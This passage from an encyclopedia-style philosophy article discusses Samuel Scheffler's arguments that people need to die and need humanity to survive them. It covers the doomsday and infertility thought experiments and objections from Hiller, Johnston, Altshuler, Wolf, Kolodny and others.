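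Scheffler told Marshall that both the knowledge of death and the fact of it shape our lives, so he would presumably deny that a false belief in one's mortality could substitute for the fact. The deceived immortal gives up archaeology to study glaciers because she wrongly believes she must choose between them. If she learned the truth, she ought to revise her plans, but she would have no reason to doubt the worth of either subject.

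### Caring about a few things at a time

Mitchell-Yellin, who worries more about change in the world than about boredom, argues that you can still value a watch once you have it, though it no longer makes sense to want it. You look after it, and you mind when it gets scratched. So an immortal could get what she values again and again and still have something to live for, but losing it might leave her with nothing. This also bears on scarcity, because immortals would outlast most of the objects, places and institutions they cared about. They could not look after all of them at once, so they would have to decide which to save first.

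Mitchell-Yellin considers an exception, in which a trustworthy oracle tells the owner that his watch will be safe forever, so he no longer has any reason to keep an eye on it. If the same were true of everything a person cared about, her situation would be much like the one Scheffler describes. Nothing she valued would need her attention, and nothing would be lost if she did something else for a century. But this would be because the things she valued were indestructible, and her own immortality would not be enough to cause it.

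Scheffler's more recent book, *One Life to Lead* (2025), suggests another source of scarcity. It gives attachments to particular people and projects a central place in a recognizably human life. Thomas Nagel, in his February 2026 review for the London Review of Books, quotes the book's description of valuing as "a selective or contrastive notion". A person can recognize the value of any number of things but cannot value them all, because valuing something takes emotional investment and a distinctive practical orientation towards it.

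That explanation does not depend on death. Nagel's review does not discuss immortality, but it seems to follow that an immortal with ordinary human powers of attention would have to be selective too. If she could keep up only five close friendships at a time, a sixth friend would see less of her than he would like, however long she had to live. Over enough centuries she might find time for everybody, but she would still have to decide whom to see this week, and a friend she put off for centuries might lose interest.

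## Why we need to die and need others to live on

Scheffler's argument about immortality completes the one he makes about the collective afterlife in the Tanner Lectures. He concludes that keeping confidence in our values requires "that we should die and others should live", as he puts it in his abstract for *Fear, Death, and Confidence*. He uses two imaginary disasters to support the claim that we need others to live on.

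### Thirty days after your death

In Scheffler's doomsday case, you will live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after you die. (The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews mistakenly says thirty years, which makes the case much milder.) Scheffler expects that you would be deeply dismayed even though you would never experience the collision, and infers that people care about more than their own experiences. He also doubts that many people would weigh the joy the asteroid would destroy against the torture it would prevent before deciding whether to mind. He takes this as a sign that people care about more than getting the best overall consequences. Valuing a thing normally includes wanting it to last, so people would hate to lose everything they value at once.

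The news would also affect what people do. Scheffler thinks a cancer researcher might well lose interest in her work, since a cure may be decades away and even one found tomorrow would not benefit patients for long. He also thinks people would be less inclined to have children or reform institutions. He accepts the objection that the researcher would simply be giving up a goal she could no longer reach. But he finds it more surprising that the prospect of their own deaths does not put researchers off in the same way, since they already work cheerfully towards cures they do not expect to live to see.

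The doomsday case also involves the violent, early deaths of your children and friends, which would be horrifying even if the rest of humanity survived. To exclude these deaths, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which no baby has been born for more than twenty-five years. Everybody can live out a normal life, yet most people have become listless, and the government has to open pornography shops to keep them interested in sex. Scheffler finds the general picture plausible. His "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities. If it is true, people's concern for the future goes beyond the particular people they love. He thinks the young would find the end of births a catastrophe even if robots could look after them in old age, so a fear of being left without care would not fully explain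 their reaction.

A novel is weak evidence for any of this, as Scheffler more or less admits. Avram Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, points out that society in James's book breaks down partly because people hoard goods for an old age without carers. In Alfonso Cuarón's film version, the fighting continues even after a child is born. Both details suggest that something besides the loss of future generations is making people miserable. But the example of the cancer researcher does not depend on the novel.

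Some things would keep their importance even if humanity were going to end. People would still want relief from severe pain, and Scheffler expects that friendship would still matter a good deal. Putting a hotel on a Monopoly board would have as much point as it does now, though he wonders whether people would still enjoy games when they had so little serious business to escape from.

### Whose survival matters more

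Everyone now alive will be dead before very long, yet world leaders don't treat this as a crisis. People who expect no life after death still marry, write books and stand for office. In the infertility case, nobody dies any sooner, yet people despair. Scheffler concludes that in one respect humanity's survival matters more to us than our own, because our ability to care about other things depends on it more. His point is mainly that people are less self-sufficient than they suppose, rather than more altruistic.

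He also describes a choice between dying sooner while humanity survives and living longer as the only person on earth. Scheffler would without hesitation choose to die sooner, largely because he thinks almost nothing would matter in a world without other people. Kolodny suggested a variant in which you live to old age among other people and humanity perishes when you do. Anyone who would still choose to die sooner cannot be doing so to avoid being alone. Scheffler puts this variant in a note and does not say what he would choose.

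So far, Scheffler has treated personal survival as something people badly want but can do without. In the third lecture, he argues that if they lived forever, they would lose confidence in the values that make them want to survive. The table lists the possibilities.

| | Humanity continues | Humanity is about to end |
|---|---|---|
| **You die** | Ordinary life: you know you will die, and you keep your values. (Scheffler discusses this.) | Doomsday or infertility: you lose confidence in many of your values. (Scheffler discusses this.) |
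| **You never die** | Personal immortality: you could not keep your present values. (Scheffler discusses this.) | You outlive everyone and go on alone forever, with neither of the things Scheffler thinks your values need. (An illustration. His own solitary survivor eventually dies.) |

Hiller thinks the comparison between the two kinds of survival is fallacious. Imagine someone crossing a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. She can survive losing the apples, but she will die if she then loses the oranges too. This does not make oranges more valuable than apples, because she could have lost them in the opposite order. Similarly, people already manage without indefinitely long lives. Losing humanity's future as well would be a catastrophe because they would then have neither. To find out which matters more, we would have to consider a world in which the people now alive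 go on living indefinitely and nobody new is born. Hiller suspects that many people, perhaps most, would prefer that world to one like ours.

Scheffler's argument about immortality might help him here. If people would lose their values by living forever, a world of permanent survivors would not be much of an alternative. But Hiller is asking about lives of indefinite length, which need not be endless, and Scheffler's argument does not count against very long lives that end. So Scheffler has not shown that humanity's survival matters *more* to us than our own, though people as they are now may still depend on humanity's survival.

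In the Boston Review in 2014, Mark Johnston objects to the comparison for another reason. The Big Bang was necessary for everything we value, but it would be absurd to say that it matters more to us than those things. Scheffler anticipates this objection with the example of oxygen. Without oxygen nothing would matter to us, but only because we would be dead, whereas we would see the end of humanity as a reason to care less about other things. We also care about humanity's future in its own right. This is a reasonable answer, but it does not show that we care more about strangers in the future than about our families. Johnston suggests testing that directly by imagining that everyone you love is in a prison that will be bombed in an hour. You can save them, but if you do, humanity will end once they have all died natural deaths. He says even this test is not quite fair, because the strangers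 greatly outnumber your family, and he does not know how he would respond to a version that corrected for that.

In *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, Roman Altshuler questions Scheffler's comparison between our own deaths and the doomsday case. People choose their projects knowing that they will die, so it is unsurprising that this knowledge leaves the projects intact. A fair parallel to the doomsday case would be people who believed they were immortal and suddenly learned that they were not. If one of them had set out to record the extinction of every star, the news would ruin her project as thoroughly as the asteroid ruins the cancer researcher's. Scheffler accepts that such a discovery would be a shock, but he doubts that people who had always known they were the last generation would be any better off, since they might lack confidence in their activities from the start.

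### Fearing what we need

Scheffler admits that it is "strange and unsettling" to need to die and yet have good reason to fear death. Two ancient arguments imply that this fear is a mistake. In his *Letter to Menoeceus*, Epicurus argues that death is nothing to us because good and evil require awareness, and death is the absence of all awareness. His Roman follower Lucretius adds that the time after our deaths should not trouble us, since the time before we were born does not.

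The doomsday case shows that people care about things they will never experience, which suggests a reply to Epicurus. Amia Srinivasan gives a more everyday example in *After the Meteor Strike* when she notes that we want our lovers to be faithful, not merely good at hiding their affairs. *How (Not) to Fear Death* (2024) traces the Epicurean argument to the assumption that only mental states affect how well a person's life goes. Without that assumption, it can be fitting to fear death. A summary of Kolodny's commentary mentions an awkward consequence of Lucretius's principle that we should not fear a future that resembles an untroubling past. Someone who is no longer bothered by last year's painful operation would have no reason to dread another next week.

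People can fear death because it will deprive them of good things they would otherwise have had. Scheffler thinks they can also feel "a special sort of panic" at the prospect that the subject of all their thoughts, including their present thoughts about death, will cease to exist (p. 102 of the book, quoted in Michael Cholbi's 2015 *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*). This panic is different from imagining that being dead will be dark or lonely. A very old woman in constant pain may have no good years left to lose, but the thought that she will soon not exist may still terrify her.

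The fear of losing future goods is easy to reconcile with needing to die. A man of fifty who is afraid of dying this year wants to die later, and he need not want to live forever. But dying later does not help someone who is afraid of ceasing to exist. She could avoid that only by never dying, and then, if Scheffler is right, she could not lead a life she valued. Kolodny's puzzle is that if ceasing to exist is bad for her, she presumably has a self-interested reason to avoid it, but it is hard to see what that reason could be when the alternative has no value for her. According to the summary, Kolodny concludes that the fear of ceasing to exist cannot be self-interested in the way that the fear of losing future goods is.

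Johnston says that Scheffler, in his reply to Kolodny, emphasizes how central mortality is to our understanding of what is worth caring about, and therefore struggles to find any real value in immortality. That explains why we would need to die, but not why it is reasonable to fear death. When Marshall asked about the apparent tension between needing our own lives to end and needing other people's to continue, Scheffler answered that both conditions must hold, and that this is just a fact about human experience and the nature of human value.

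A better answer may be that people can reasonably fear something without preferring the alternative. A patient may dread an amputation he has every reason to have, because losing a leg is bad even when keeping it would be worse. Death could be bad in the same way. Fearing death still seems stranger, perhaps because the patient will live to enjoy the benefit of his amputation, whereas a mortal has already had any benefit of mortality by the time she dies.

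Another proposal is that people who wish for immortality partly want control over when they die. In the Indian epic *Mahabharata*, the warrior Bhishma cannot die until he chooses to. He falls in battle and lies on a bed of arrows, passing on his wisdom until he is ready to die. Most people have no such choice, and they may be angry as well as afraid. Scheffler quotes the Spanish writer Miguel de Unamuno's protest, "They are stealing my I!" A woman can be furious at the thought of dying in a stupid accident at forty and still accept that she must die eventually.

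This explains much of what people feel about death. But control over the date might not satisfy them for long, since Bhishma would presumably have preferred not to be lying on arrows at all. And someone with his gift who had chosen the day of her death might still panic the evening before at the thought of no longer existing, so the proposal does not solve Kolodny's puzzle.

### What the last generation could value

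In the film *Annie Hall*, nine-year-old Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Scheffler thinks Alvy might have a point if this were going to happen soon after his death. Susan Wolf disagrees. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she accepts that news of humanity's extinction would be disorienting at first, but sees no good reason why people should not eventually "snap out of it". They could still create beauty, gain wisdom and help one another.

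Wolf asks how people ought to react, whereas the afterlife conjecture is about how they would react. Scheffler told Marshall that our reactions would teach us something about ourselves even if they were mistaken, and that he thinks they would be justified in a wide range of cases. In the lectures, Scheffler imagines a drug that would give people in a doomed world the false belief that humanity will survive. Before taking it, they would not expect it to make their work worthwhile again. So they must think the value of their work depends on whether humanity really has a future, though he says they could be wrong about that.

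Scheffler is surely right about cancer research but less certain about intellectual work, such as a historian's research on Bulgarian military history. Harry Frankfurt thinks a painter could find great satisfaction in producing a marvellous painting even if nobody would be alive to see it after doomsday. Altshuler responds by imagining Frankfurt on an island that will sink, undiscovered, soon after he dies, and asks whether he would bother to write his reply to Scheffler. He probably wouldn't, but he might still paint. Altshuler also notes that the infertility case would make some projects more urgent. If people can keep the African rhino alive until they are gone, they will have saved it from humanity for good. Wolf's point seems strongest when applied to helping others, because the last people on earth would still fall ill and be frightened.

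Johnston raises a further difficulty. Suppose people can lead value-laden lives only if some of their successors do too. Humanity will end some day, and the last generation will not lead value-laden lives because it will have no successors. Then the generation before it cannot either, nor the one before that, and so on back to us. He compares this to a Ponzi scheme, which pays each investor with the next one's money and so always needs another investor.

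Johnston is not sure that Scheffler accepts this strong version. Scheffler says only that humanity should survive for "a healthy and indefinitely long period" after our deaths. If mere survival is enough, only the generations near the end are in trouble. But Johnston doubts that this weaker version is stable, because he finds a future without any value-laden lives at least as demoralizing as no future at all.

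The argument works only if all our values depend on humanity's future, and Scheffler thinks that many do, but not all. If the last people could still have friends and some things worth doing, the generation before them would have successors whose lives were worth something, so no loss of value would pass back to earlier generations. Johnston's own solution is that conversation, food, music and making love are good now, whatever happens later. That seems right, but the more of life it covers, the less reason we have to think that extinction should undermine our values, as Wolf says.

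### Whether one claim supports the other

Altshuler thinks it matters to us that other people will be alive after we die largely because we want to leave traces, such as children, works of art or memories in other people's minds. He draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that survival is a matter of degree. After my death nobody will be me, but my thoughts may still influence some people's thoughts. If that counts as surviving a little, or even if people only feel that it does, caring about humanity's future is partly a way of caring about one's own future.

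On this account, people need successors *because* they die. An immortal could finish her own research and wouldn't need anyone to take it over. Relying on others therefore looks like the best that mortals can do, and their need for successors doesn't support the claim that they need to be mortal.

Cholbi asks what view of time and value someone must hold to want humanity to continue. Scheffler describes valuing as partly an attempt to control time, since people keep up commitments through the years and hope that others will carry them on. Cholbi contrasts this with the outlook of people the philosopher Galen Strawson calls Episodics, who have little sense of their lives as continuing stories. They could still want humanity to survive, because more good lives would then be lived, or out of sympathy for the last people, who would suffer. To them, time is just room for good things to happen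 in. This shows that one can want humanity to last without accepting Scheffler's views about mortality. But it does not explain the doomsday case, which is about why a cancer researcher's work should seem less worthwhile today.

So either of Scheffler's claims could be false and the other true. Even if immortals could keep their values, mortal researchers would still depend on the people who come after them. And even if the last generation could go on caring about beauty and one another, that might be only because their own time was short.

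In *Death and the Afterlife*, a review essay named after Scheffler's book, Marc Davidson (2015) goes further and argues that Scheffler's claim about humanity's future undermines his reasons for rejecting immortality. The two do seem to be in some tension. Scheffler does not think we would object if humanity went on forever, and people devote themselves to sciences and traditions that have no planned end. If an enterprise can be worth joining even though it never ends, it is less obvious that a life must end to be worth living. Scheffler could answer that each member of an endless tradition still has only a short time to contribute, but that reply relies on his argument about scarce time.

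The two needs also differ in that we will die whatever we do, whereas humanity's survival depends partly on us. Scheffler gives climate change and nuclear proliferation as examples of threats we can act against, and he told Marshall that many of us don't worry enough about such things. He would like us to see future generations less as a source of burdensome obligations and more as people we depend on.

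Hiller thinks our record on climate change suggests that we do not care much about future generations. Johnston adds that if we want successors only because our own projects need them, a few generations may be enough. Even horrible global warming might then be acceptable to us if it came late enough. To protect people who will live long after those few generations, we would have to care about them for their own sake.
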